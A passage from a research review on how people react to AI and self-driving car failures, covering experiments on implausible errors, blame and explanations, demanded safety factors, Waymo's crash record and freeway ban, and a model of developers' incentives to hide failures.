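Neither group learned why Dewey had failed. But readers could partly explain the near miss, because they could see that the chatbot had picked up "car seat" and missed "which brand". The baby-food answer gave them no similar clue. Implausible errors are therefore often unexplained too, at least to the people who see them, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of implausibility from the effect of lacking an explanation.

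Some parents may also have missed the milder errors. The panel that rated usefulness was warned in its instructions that an answer can look useful at a glance when it is not. A parent who reads a little less closely could mistake advice on installing a car seat for a helpful reply, and would then keep trusting the chatbot because she had not seen it fail.

### People beside the railway

In both of these experiments, the worst outcome was a wrong sum or a useless piece of advice. Müller studied a setting where an error could kill. Thirty-three people in Dresden watched 48 sequences of ten still images showing people on or near railway tracks, and rated how well an AI had detected everyone in them. The AI was fictitious, and Müller added red highlights by hand to mark the people it had supposedly found.

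In a third of the sequences, the system highlighted everybody. In another third, it missed somebody who was harder to make out than the others because they were small, in poor contrast, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. In the remaining third, it missed somebody in plain sight. To keep the scenes comparable, Müller grouped them in threes by theme, such as three different people lying on the tracks, and rotated them so that each scene appeared with each kind of result for different participants.

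On a scale from 0 to 100, perfect detection was rated 95.0, plausible misses 66.2 and implausible misses 53.9. Plausible misses lowered the rating by about 29 points, and missing somebody obvious lowered it by another 12. Even when the missed people were barely visible, the rating was only about 70.

When participants rated each image separately, the average gap between plausible and implausible misses was 5.5 points, less than half the gap when they rated whole sequences. An obvious lapse seems to count for more when people make an overall judgement than when they rate each moment separately, and the public usually judges an accident as a whole.

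The position of the missed person affected ratings far more than plausibility did. The average rating was 36.3 when the system missed a hard-to-see person close to the train and in its path, and 81.9 when the person was far away and to the side. Müller had told participants that the system could not assess danger and that its only job was to find people, but they seem to have rated it on avoiding a collision, which was the job they cared about. Their written comments fit this interpretation. About 15% mentioned how far the person was from the train and 14% that the person was on the tracks, but only 6% mentioned how easy the person was to see.

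A breakdown by position also raises doubts about the 12-point penalty for implausibility.

| Position of the missed person | Plausible miss | Implausible miss |
|---|---|---|
| In the train's path, under 40 m away | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| In its path, farther away | 56.9 to 62.3 | 45.7 |
| To the side, under 40 m away | 68.6 | 63.7 |
| To the side, farther away | 76.5 to 81.9 | 66.9 |

*Average ratings from 0 to 100. Where two figures appear, they are for 40–80 m and for more than 80 m.*

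Participants judged implausible misses more harshly mainly when the person was far from the train. When the person was close, the difference was small or reversed. A plausible miss at a distance was often a tiny figure whom the train still had time to detect or brake for, so participants may have been responding to the remaining time. Müller acknowledges this problem and adds another. Hard-to-see people tended to appear at the start of a sequence, when the system just needed longer to find them, whereas in the implausible misses it often lost somebody it had already found. Losing a person is strange behaviour in itself, and many of the written comments complained about it.

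Two further experiments, each with 33 new participants, confirmed the effect of danger. Neither included implausible misses, so the evidence on plausibility comes only from the first 33 participants, and from scenes in which plausibility was confounded with danger and timing. In real accidents, a reaction to the severity of what happened, or nearly happened, can easily be mistaken for a reaction to the oddness of the error. For example, a bus's failure to brake for a pedestrian in plain view is both dangerous and odd.

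### Blatant mistakes

People may also judge easy errors more harshly because they can be sure they are errors. In a 2026 conference presentation, *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman define a blatant mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognize as a mistake. This differs slightly from an implausible error, since an extra zero in a printed sum may be blatant to any reader even though people often make the same slip.

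Across four experiments, participants relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make blatant mistakes. Two of the experiments, one using a statistical model for numerical estimates and the other a large language model for reasoning problems, compared these with mistakes that were just as wrong but harder to spot. In both, the blatant mistakes reduced reliance more. Since the size of the error was the same, people must have been responding to how visible it was or to what they inferred from it about the algorithm. Another experiment directly replicated an influential earlier study of algorithm aversion, and its results suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion found in that study.

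The avoidance weakened when Müller-Trede and colleagues increased participants' expertise. People who know more about a task may also recognize the subtler mistakes, so the blatant ones no longer stand out. Or they may better understand how a capable method can produce a silly answer.

In the estimation and reasoning experiments, participants avoided another person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that made the same one. This agrees with the mathematics experiment, where failing an easy problem hurt people's opinion of a human at least as much as their opinion of ChatGPT. Together, the findings suggest that people apply the same general rule about competence to humans and machines. People could still judge machines more harshly in practice, because machines more often combine expert performance with failures that no competent person would commit. The abstract reports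 the direction of these effects but not their size, so it does little to help estimate the penalty.

### When the machine gives a reason

Opacity has had a smaller effect than its prominence in public debate would suggest. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) kept the decision fixed and varied whether an AI system gave a reason for it. In their first study, 209 Americans read about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI system rejects. Some read no reason, some read that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, and some read that the system had rejected her because she is a woman. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and the company that used it each deserved.

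A second study, with 406 people, made the possible harm more serious. Taylor goes to an emergency room after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm, and an AI system classes her as non-critical. The ordinary reason for this classification is that she has no pre-existing conditions, and the discriminatory reason is again her sex. After eight hours, either a doctor examines her and prescribes medication, or she has a heart attack and dies without proper care. A third study, with 538 people, added cases of kidney failure and discrimination against a Black patient.

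Participants noticed the reasons, since they rated systems that gave a reason as better at explaining themselves. But across the three studies combined, an ordinary reason did not change how much they blamed the system, the developer or the user. A discriminatory reason increased blame of the developer most, of the user somewhat, and of the system hardly at all. The patient's death increased blame of all three, and of the hospital in particular.

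Given this null result, an ordinary reason probably doesn't reduce blame by much, if at all. About 770 of the 1,153 participants were in the groups that received either no reason or an ordinary one, and a comparison of that size has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

However, a reason for a decision is different from the cause of a failure. People who read "no pre-existing conditions" learned how the system reached its classification, but not why software meant to pick out urgent cases let that fact outweigh classic symptoms of a heart attack. People who read no reason had no grounds to think that nobody knew it, and could assume that the hospital or the developer would find out. Lima and colleagues cite a more relevant early study, in which users were blamed less when machines explained why they had made a mistake.

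Blame is also an awkward measure for this purpose. Lima and colleagues sorted participants' written comments and found that blame depended most on whether a person thought a machine could be blamed at all. Of the 993 people whose comments they could classify, 174 rejected the idea and gave the machine almost no blame. Details about the failure could not have changed those ratings much, but some of these people might still have refused treatment in that hospital.

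Another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux varied how opaque an AI appeared, and the opaque version led to better decisions. Participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and saw each result. People did better on the easy problems and the AI did better on the hard ones. For 59 participants, the AI was named Morgan and had a human-like logo, and its answers appeared as if somebody were typing them. For another 58, the researchers called it a "black box" and gave it no human-like features. At the end, 55% of the Morgan group made the best choice, which was to use the AI only for hard problems, compared with 73% of the black-box group. The AI was given both kinds of problem by 34% of the Morgan group and 15% of the black-box group.

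An earlier sample of 309 people showed the same fall in blanket use of the AI but no improvement in choices, apparently because many participants misjudged which problems people find hard. The black-box description also lowered participants' expectations from the start, though the effect on blanket use remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Presenting the AI as plainly non-human may have discouraged participants from judging its results by human standards. If so, admitting that a system is strange could soften people's reaction when it fails in a strange way, but the experiment did not test reactions to a single serious failure.

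### Bids for a tool that fails at easy things

The clearest evidence that people do not penalise AI more for failing at easy tasks comes from *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed each of 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times. Half the participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and the other half saw it fail on the most complex.

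Participants then wrote descriptions for new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool draw them, which earned them 50 cents for each success. The experimenters picked a price at random, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

More failures lowered the bids, from an average of 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants bid an average of 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.161). The type of failure also did not matter more when there were several failures.

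Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy tasks to do more harm than failures on hard ones. They suggest this did not happen because people may care more about whether they can predict a machine's failures than about whether a person would fail in the same places. People readily use calculators, for example, which are superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Participants in this experiment saw the diagrams in rough order of difficulty, so they could learn that the tool failed on simple diagrams as easily as they could learn that it failed on complex ones. Both groups could predict the tool about equally well. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) makes the related theoretical point that users who cannot tell where a system fails may reasonably refuse it even if its average accuracy is good.

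This explanation is attractive because it distinguishes odd failures from unpredictable ones. A car that always ignores stationary vehicles at motorway speed behaves absurdly, but its owner can learn to brake for it. Passengers on the bus that failed to brake for no known reason cannot learn to anticipate the failure. The experiment did not vary predictability separately, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

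### How far the results conflict

Unreasonable answers put parents off a chatbot, while easy failures barely affected bids for a diagram tool. Much of this conflict disappears when both effects are expressed in standard deviations. Anthis and colleagues designed their diagram experiment to detect a difference of about five cents, or 0.3 standard deviations. They found a difference of about one cent, with a standard error of about one cent, so their data are still compatible with a true effect of three cents, or nearly 0.2 standard deviations. The gap between 49% and 39% in the parenting experiment is also about 0.2 standard deviations. The diagram experiment therefore rules out a large penalty for easy failures, but not one of the size that Dreyfuss and Raux found among parents.

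The bids were also an insensitive measure. If new tasks resemble the ones already seen, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth an expected 45 cents, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25. Yet bids fell by only 6 cents between these two records, perhaps because participants doubted their own ability to write a good description. If such a large difference in reliability moves the bids so little, the effect of a subtler difference in the kind of error could easily go undetected. In the same experiment, however, participants' ratings of how much AI would help them fell 0.09 points further after easy failures than after hard ones (p = 0.036). Anthis and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people judged a model less accurate if its errors fell on tasks labelled "easy".

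The contrast between easy and hard also varied across the studies. The simplest diagrams had three boxes and the most complex had seven, and few adults would find either too difficult. The mathematics problems ranged from ones almost everybody solves to ones most people get wrong, and the unhelpful answers about parenting ranged from near misses to non sequiturs. Müller showed every participant both plausible and implausible misses, which tends to sharpen differences because participants can compare the two, whereas each parent saw only one kind of failure.

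Choices are better evidence of what people will do than ratings are, but the choices in these experiments required little sacrifice. A parent who turned down the chatbot got a collection of good articles instead, free of charge. A resident who turns down a driverless bus may face a long wait for the alternative, which would discourage refusing out of mild suspicion. But the bus could also injure somebody, and none of the experiments measured behaviour with that much at stake. The participants, mostly American internet users or volunteers from a German university's participant pool, had no personal stake in the accidents they imagined.

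The experiments provide evidence of a modest penalty for implausible errors, but not for opacity itself. The penalty appears more clearly in what people believe about a machine than in what they will pay to use it. Lima and colleagues found no effect of a stated reason on blame, even when a patient died, although blame may be the wrong measure. The number of failures, the danger to the people involved and the unfairness of the reason had larger effects.

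### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared people told that investigators had found the cause of a serious accident with people told that investigators had searched for the cause and failed to find it. The hospital studies come closest, because they varied both whether a patient died and whether a reason was given, but they left unclear in both versions whether anyone knew what had gone wrong with the system.

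Such an experiment might be based on the two bus fleets. All participants read that a driverless bus has seriously injured a pedestrian. In one version, engineers trace the failure to a loose cable that cut off the signal to the brakes. In the other, they search just as thoroughly and find no cause. With about 390 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

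However, readers of the loose-cable version may be calmer only because they expect the company to fix every bus. The experiment would therefore need a third group, who read that the company knows the cause but has not yet repaired the fleet. The reaction also depends on what the cause is. An explanation that the company skipped a safety test could anger people more than no explanation, just as the discriminatory reasons raised the blame on developers.

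The researchers would also have to vary plausibility separately, by having the pedestrian either stand in plain view or step out from behind a van. A version with a human driver who cannot say why he did not brake would show whether an unknown cause counts against machines in particular. People may find that driver just as unsettling, since Müller-Trede and colleagues found that participants avoided both people and algorithms after blatant mistakes.

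Finally, participants in the experiment would need to say how often such buses could injure somebody and still be acceptable, because the studies so far covered only blame, trust, performance or price.

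## How much safer than people a machine is asked to be

Researchers have to ask people about rates of harm to find out how much risk they would accept from a machine. Most of this work concerns self-driving cars. Some researchers ask people to accept or reject a series of stated risks, and others ask for the lowest level of safety at which they would ride.

### Accepting or rejecting a stated risk

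Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, used the first method with 499 people, a convenience sample from the Chinese city of Tianjin, according to Claims Journal (2018). They randomly assigned about half to think about ordinary cars and the rest to imagine a future with self-driving cars. Everyone read statistics on road casualties and then considered a series of death rates, from one death a year per 1,000 people down to one per 10 million. For each rate they chose one of four answers: never accept, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully accept. Because each person considered only one kind of car, nobody had to compare machines with human drivers or admit to holding one to a stricter standard.

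For each rate, the researchers counted the share of people who chose "easy to accept" or "fully accept". They then fitted a curve to each group's answers:

share who accept = a − b × ln(risk)

Because of the logarithm, each halving of the risk raises the share of people who accept it by the same amount, whatever the starting risk. For deaths, a was −0.535 and b was 0.079 with human drivers, compared with −0.539 and 0.072 with self-driving cars. Setting the share to 0.5 and solving for the risk gives the rate that half of people would accept, which was about 2.1 deaths a year per million people for human drivers and 0.5 for self-driving cars. Self-driving cars therefore had to be 4.3 times as safe. The coefficients given here are rounded, so recalculating from them gives slightly different figures. The average ratio over acceptance rates from 30% to 80% was 4.7, which led to the often-quoted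 result that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe.

In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers described this as the result of a single survey and "not conclusive". *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, a follow-up by Liu, Wang and Vincent, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and analysed milder harms in both countries.

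| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

*How many times as safe as a human-driven car a self-driving car had to be for the same share of people to accept it, averaged over acceptance rates from 30% to 80%.*

These averages cover a wide range. A self-driving car has to be 3.0 times as safe with respect to deaths to satisfy 30% of Koreans, and 8.7 times as safe to satisfy 80%. Some of the Chinese figures are extrapolations. The curve puts the death rate that 70% of people would accept from self-driving cars at 0.03 per million, but the lowest rate anyone considered was 0.1 per million. Without the 70% and 80% levels, the Chinese average drops from 4.7 to about 4.

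These ratios make the difference in attitude look larger than it is. The Chinese curve for self-driving cars is so flat that the death rate must fall fourfold for another 10% of people to accept it. People may therefore require machines to be four times safer even though the share who accept a given risk is only about ten percentage points lower for machines than for human drivers. If people were more sensitive to the size of a risk, the same gap would produce a much smaller ratio.

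### Two possible baselines

Liu, Yang and Xu based their factor of four to five on the harm people say they would accept from human drivers rather than the harm human drivers actually cause, so it is not quite a demanded safety factor. The World Health Organization estimated 188 road deaths a year per million people in China, about 90 times the 2.1 that half of respondents would accept from human-driven cars. Measured against the actual death rate, the demanded safety factor was about 376 in China and 38 in South Korea.

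Such figures are hard to take literally, because people who would accept only a ninetieth of the present risk still travel by road every day. Respondents may have been stating their ideal, or they may have been confused by very small numbers and chosen something near the middle of the list. In South Korea, half the respondents accepted one death per 100,000 people from human drivers, which is exactly the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. The ratio between the two groups is more reliable than either absolute figure, because both groups saw the same list and any general tendency to answer too strictly should largely cancel out.

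The researchers also excluded people who gave identical answers to most questions. This is a sensible way to remove careless respondents, but it could also remove people who sincerely think no rate of road deaths is acceptable.

### Trust, fear and a car five times as safe

The follow-up also looked at why people accept less risk from a machine. In one study, 292 Chinese students imagined riding in a taxi that was as safe as human drivers are on average. Some read that a person was driving and others that the car drove itself. On a ten-point scale, they rated the acceptability of the risk at 5.44 with the human driver and 4.71 with the self-driving car. They also trusted the self-driving car less (5.37 against 6.38) and feared it much more (6.31 against 3.96). A study of 273 South Korean students found the same pattern.

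In both studies, the difference in trust, but not the difference in fear, statistically accounted for much of the difference in acceptable risk. Fear mattered more for the Korean students' willingness to ride. Everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, so the analysis cannot establish that low trust caused low acceptance. But people may not have believed the stated safety level. Someone who suspects that a self-driving car causes four times as many deaths as its developer admits would reasonably ask for a stated risk four times lower. Part of the extra safety people demand may therefore be a margin for doubt, which better evidence could reduce.

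In a final study, 120 Koreans read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver. They rated its risk about as acceptable as that of an ordinary taxi in the previous study (4.61 and 4.62) and were about as willing to ride in it, though they still found it more frightening. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation of the factor of four to five, but the support is weaker than that because they did not test a taxi two or three times as safe, which might have been rated just as acceptable. None of these surveys mentioned how the car would fail or whether anyone could explain the failure, so they cannot show how much of the demand for extra safety comes from aversion to inexplicable failures.

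### Drivers who think they are safer than the car

Someone who believes they drive much more safely than average has little reason to switch to a self-driving car that is 10% safer than the average driver. Most people rate themselves above average, a tendency psychologists call the better-than-average effect. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) tested how much this effect and algorithm aversion each contribute to the demand for safety, using three preregistered studies with 4,566 Americans in total.

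The first study used a nationally representative sample of 1,745 people. Half stated how much safer than the average human a self-driving car would have to be for them to accept a ride in it, from 0% (the same accident rate) to 100% (no accidents). The other half answered the same question about a human driver working for Uber or Lyft. All participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if all Americans drove the way they themselves do.

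The median answer to this last question was 66%, which implies that the median respondent felt about three times as safe as the average driver. Only 11% of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average.

A median of 66% is surprisingly high but logically possible. If a small number of reckless people cause most accidents, the typical driver causes fewer than the average. Respondents also had no way to describe themselves as worse than average, and Shariff and colleagues suspect that many misread the question as asking for their rank among drivers. So in the second study, 896 people gave their rank. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. Since only half of drivers can be in the safer half, many respondents must have been wrong.

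The researchers used logistic regression to separate the two effects. It estimates how each factor changes the odds of accepting a ride, which are the share of people who accept divided by the share who refuse. If the odds fall from 1 to 0.23, for example, acceptance falls from 50% to 19%. The table converts the published coefficients into odds ratios.

| Safety of the car | Effect of rating oneself safer than the car | Effect of a human driver on people who don't rate themselves safer | Effect of a human driver on people who do |
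|---|---|---|---|
| *Study 1: accidents avoided* | | | |
| 50% | 0.23 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 0.23 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| *Study 2: drivers outperformed* | | | |
| 50% | 0.58 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.54 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 5.5 | 1.4 |

*Numbers below 1 mean lower odds of accepting the ride, and numbers above 1 mean higher odds. The first column of results is for self-driving cars.*

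In the first study, people's opinion of their own driving mattered more than whether the driver was a human or a machine. The odds of accepting a ride in the car were less than a quarter as high among people who thought they drove more safely than it did, while replacing the machine with an equally safe human at most doubled the odds. In the second study, the type of driver mattered more, at least among people who did not think they drove more safely than the car. The relative size of the two effects therefore depends heavily on how researchers ask about safety, and neither effect accounts for a fixed share of the extra safety people demand from machines.

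The last column shows that people who thought they were safer than the car made little distinction between human and machine drivers, and at the 50% level of the second study they preferred the machine. Perhaps they reject both because they expect to drive better than either.

In the second study, 19 respondents were willing to ride in a self-driving car that ranked at the bottom of all drivers for safety, but only one was willing to ride with a human who ranked there. The 19 are presumably enthusiasts who want to try the technology whatever its record.

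### Correcting people's opinion of their own driving

If people demand so much because they overrate themselves, they should demand less when they rate themselves more modestly. Shariff and colleagues tested this in their third study, with 1,925 online workers. They told half of the participants about the better-than-average effect, using driving as one example. These participants' average estimate of their own rank fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also became less demanding of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change detectably.

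So it is doubtful that people's high opinion of their own driving causes them to demand very safe machines, even though the two are correlated. The correlation may arise because both questions used similar sliders and some people gave high answers to both. Or people may have separate reasons for wanting a very safe machine, which remain after they admit to being ordinary drivers.

On average, participants in this study wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Those levels are 29 and 18 percentile points above the median driver. This suggests that participants asked for only about 11 of the 29 extra points, or somewhat over a third, because the driver was a machine. These ranks can't be converted into a demanded safety factor, because nobody in the study knew how much safer a driver at the 79th percentile is than the median driver.

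Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found a similar preference among American drivers. Most wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed their own driving was before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one, or even allow them on public roads.

Judging a self-driving car against one's own driving makes sense when deciding whether to ride in or buy one, since a careful driver who switches to an average car takes on more risk. It makes less sense as a condition for allowing the cars at all, because a robotaxi carrying someone else replaces whoever would otherwise have driven, including tired and drunk drivers. Being an excellent driver doesn't protect someone crossing the road, so people who use their own supposed ability as the standard for public roads are asking for more than their safety as pedestrians requires.

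### The crash record of Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the best-documented driverless fleet in the United States. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a study comparing Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 4.06 for human drivers.

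This comparison took a lot of work because companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while people do not report around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers therefore read the description of every reported incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that 22% of the 736 automated-vehicle crashes met this standard, including doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel, which drove about 50 million miles in total.

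On these figures the fleet is

4.06 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 3.2

times as safe as human drivers. To meet a factor of four, it would need to have at most 4.06 ÷ 4 ≈ 1.02 crashes per million miles, and for a factor of five at most 4.06 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.81. It falls short of both, although the statistical uncertainty is large enough that the true factor could be anywhere from 2.5 to 4.

This calculation, however, takes a factor of four to five from questions about deaths and applies it to the institute's count of crashes, most of which injured nobody. It also applies a ratio of stated preferences to an actual crash rate. Using a separate factor for each type of harm removes at least the first problem.

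| Harm | Factor that people asked for | Waymo's factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 3.5 | 2.7 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Injury | 2.4 to 4.0 | 5.3 (3.1 to 9.1) |
| Death | 4.7 to 5.5 | Unknown |

*The factors that people asked for are the Chinese and South Korean averages. Waymo's factors are human crash rates divided by Waymo's.*

For injuries, the fleet appears to be safer than people asked it to be. This result needs some caution, because 31 of the 64 cars that crashed had no passengers to injure. In another seven crashes, the records do not show whether anyone was hurt. Counting every crash with unknown injuries as an injury crash, for both human drivers and Waymo, lowers the factor from 5.3 to 4.0. In its own analysis, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (a factor of 5.6) and 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death (a factor of 20).

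Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes during the study period, but this is weak evidence that they are safer than human drivers. At the human rate of about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, 1.1 would be expected in 50 million miles, so human drivers would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of the same record. To be 95% confident that a fleet's rate is below a quarter of the human rate, a regulator would need to see about 540 million miles without a fatal crash, or about 680 million for a fifth. People are strictest about fatal crashes, and these are also the harm for which it takes longest to find out whether a machine is safe enough for them.

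The factor also varies from city to city. Waymo was 4.2 times as safe as human drivers in Phoenix but only 1.5 times as safe in San Francisco. Human drivers had 4.63 reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 2.40 in San Francisco, a much larger difference than between Waymo's rates of 1.10 and 1.56. Part of the difference between the human rates may come from reporting rules, because police in Arizona record crashes with as little as $300 of damage, while the threshold in California is $1,000. If a single factor were required nationwide, the same car could be acceptable in one city and unacceptable in another.

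### What riders do

Many people ride in these cars, despite what the surveys might suggest. By late 2025, Waymo provided more than a million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to company figures reported by CBS News. It operated in five cities at the time. By November 2026 it served 15, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

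This does not prove that the surveys were wrong. If the average customer takes four rides a month, a million monthly rides come from 250,000 people, in a region with more than 17 million inhabitants. In the survey by Shariff and colleagues, 11% of Americans said they would ride in a car only 10% safer than average, and that share of the region's population would be more than enough to fill the fleet. Riders also consider price, waiting time and curiosity. And the figures don't show whether pedestrians and other drivers accept the cars, since they share the road with them whether or not they choose to ride.

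Experience could still change people's minds. Shariff and colleagues mention many anecdotes of passengers who were nervous when they got into a self-driving car but soon felt comfortable, perhaps too comfortable. Hardly any of their respondents, or of those in China and South Korea, had ridden in the kind of car they were judging. A survey of people before and after their first few rides would show whether familiarity reduces how many times safer they demand the car be, as the experiments on conventional and unconventional methods suggest it might.

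### One death in Arizona

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Polls by the American Automobile Association, cited by Shariff and colleagues, found that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. A fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system also made news in those months, so the rise cannot be attributed to the Uber crash alone. About 37,000 people died on American roads that year, and none of the other deaths received comparable attention. Teoh and colleagues name the Uber crash and a 2023 crash involving Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, as two that were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down a driverless programme.

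A single death is a reason for concern when a fleet has driven very little, so the reaction to Uber was not simply an overreaction. If a test fleet kills somebody in its first three million miles, its fatality rate so far is about 15 times the human rate. One death is too few to establish the true rate, but it is a good reason to stop and investigate. The public reaction could therefore reflect concern about crash rates or about the strangeness of the failure.

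Shariff and colleagues suggest that developers' promises made the reaction worse. Advocates had often said that self-driving cars would prevent 90% or more of road deaths, a figure that assumes the cars would prevent every crash involving human error and cause no new kinds of crash. Earlier research on betrayal aversion found that people react especially badly when something meant to protect them causes harm. In one experiment, participants awarded higher damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator. In another, participants preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm, even though the second was safer overall. People may react the same way when a car sold as a safety device kills someone.

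### Closed lanes and school buses

Waymo's problems in 2025 and 2026 are more informative, because by then its fleet had a long and good crash record. In December 2025, the company recalled its software after its cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported that the federal road safety regulator had begun to examine whether the recall worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query*, a page in The Machine Record, a registry of AI incidents. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

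Waymo's cars also had trouble with roadworks. The company paused its freeway rides in May 2026, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because they might drive into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It resumed freeway service later that year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. A video of the second incident spread widely.

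On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The company then stopped freeway rides in every other market. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. Within days of the ban's announcement, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control such as police hand signals. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles.

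Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. Four months earlier, the insurance institute had published its finding of 68% fewer crashes, which Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called a key milestone for earning public trust. Smart Cities Dive reported that Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, warned at the time against judging the cars by "a single viral video".

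### Crash rates or strange behaviour?

The freeway ban plainly did not follow from Waymo's crash rate. But that does not make it a response to strangeness, for several reasons.

The institute's study contained no freeway driving, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the period it covered. A good record on city streets is limited evidence about how a car will behave at much higher speeds near road workers. California's response was correspondingly narrow, restricting the cars where they had failed and letting them continue on other streets.

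A near miss can also be informative before any crash occurs. A car that enters a closed lane may encounter a worker there, and waiting for enough injuries to calculate a rate would protect workers poorly. In Müller's railway study, too, danger counted for more than how obvious the mistake was.

The department also cited "recurring incursions" that earlier corrective measures had failed to stop. If the oddness of the behaviour had been decisive, the ban would probably have come after the first few closed lanes, rather than after a recall, a pause and a return to service. But repetition is related to inexplicability. When a fix fails, the most likely explanations are that the engineers misunderstood the cause or found only some of several causes. A regulator then has good reason to doubt the next fix too, even if the developer gives a clear account of what went wrong.

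The strangeness of these errors may still have played a part. Most human drivers would recognize a row of cones or a police officer's signal, so the errors were implausible as well as dangerous, and the video let millions of people see one. Teoh and colleagues mention another Waymo incident that offers a rough comparison. A car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. The closed-lane incidents contributed to a ban, which is a harsher response, even though they caused no reported injuries. But the school-zone crash was a single event and the closed-lane incidents were part of a pattern, so the comparison cannot separate a reaction to odd behaviour from a reaction to repeated failure.

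## When developers gain by hiding a failure

Waymo's freeway ban and the reaction to Uber's fatal crash show how much a developer can lose when people see its machine fail. A company that fears such a loss can work harder to prevent failures and to explain those that still happen. It can also conceal failures by withholding, delaying or blurring information that regulators or the public would want. Public aversion increases what a developer loses by being honest about a failure, so it could encourage concealment as well as safety.

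### A simple model of the choice

The following model is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose a self-driving car fails in a way that nobody outside the company has noticed. If the company discloses the failure, it loses an amount D in custom and permits. If it says nothing, there is a probability q that somebody finds out. The company then loses D after all, plus a penalty F for having hidden the failure, which includes fines and any further loss of permits or trust. On average hiding costs q(D + F), so it pays whenever

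q(D + F) < D.

For honesty to be cheaper, the penalty has to satisfy

F > D × (1 − q) ÷ q.

| Chance of discovery (q) | Penalty needed if D = $100 million | Penalty needed if D = $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $11 million | $22 million |
| 0.5 | $100 million | $200 million |
| 0.2 | $400 million | $800 million |
| 0.05 | $1,900 million | $3,800 million |

The necessary penalty grows in proportion to D. If the public becomes more averse to machine failures and the company's loss doubles, a fine that was just large enough to deter hiding must also double. A regulator can respond with bigger fines or by making discovery more likely. When D is $100 million, raising q from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the necessary penalty by $300 million. Raising q is useful because legislators usually cap fines, and no company can pay more than it owns.

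Explanations also change the sums. Suppose the company can spend $10 million on finding and explaining the cause, and that a good explanation reduces its loss by 40%. Disclosure then costs 10 + 60 = $70 million. If the company hides the failure and somebody finds out, it loses the full $100 million, because few people will believe an explanation from a company that has just been caught. At q = 0.5, hiding costs more than disclosure once

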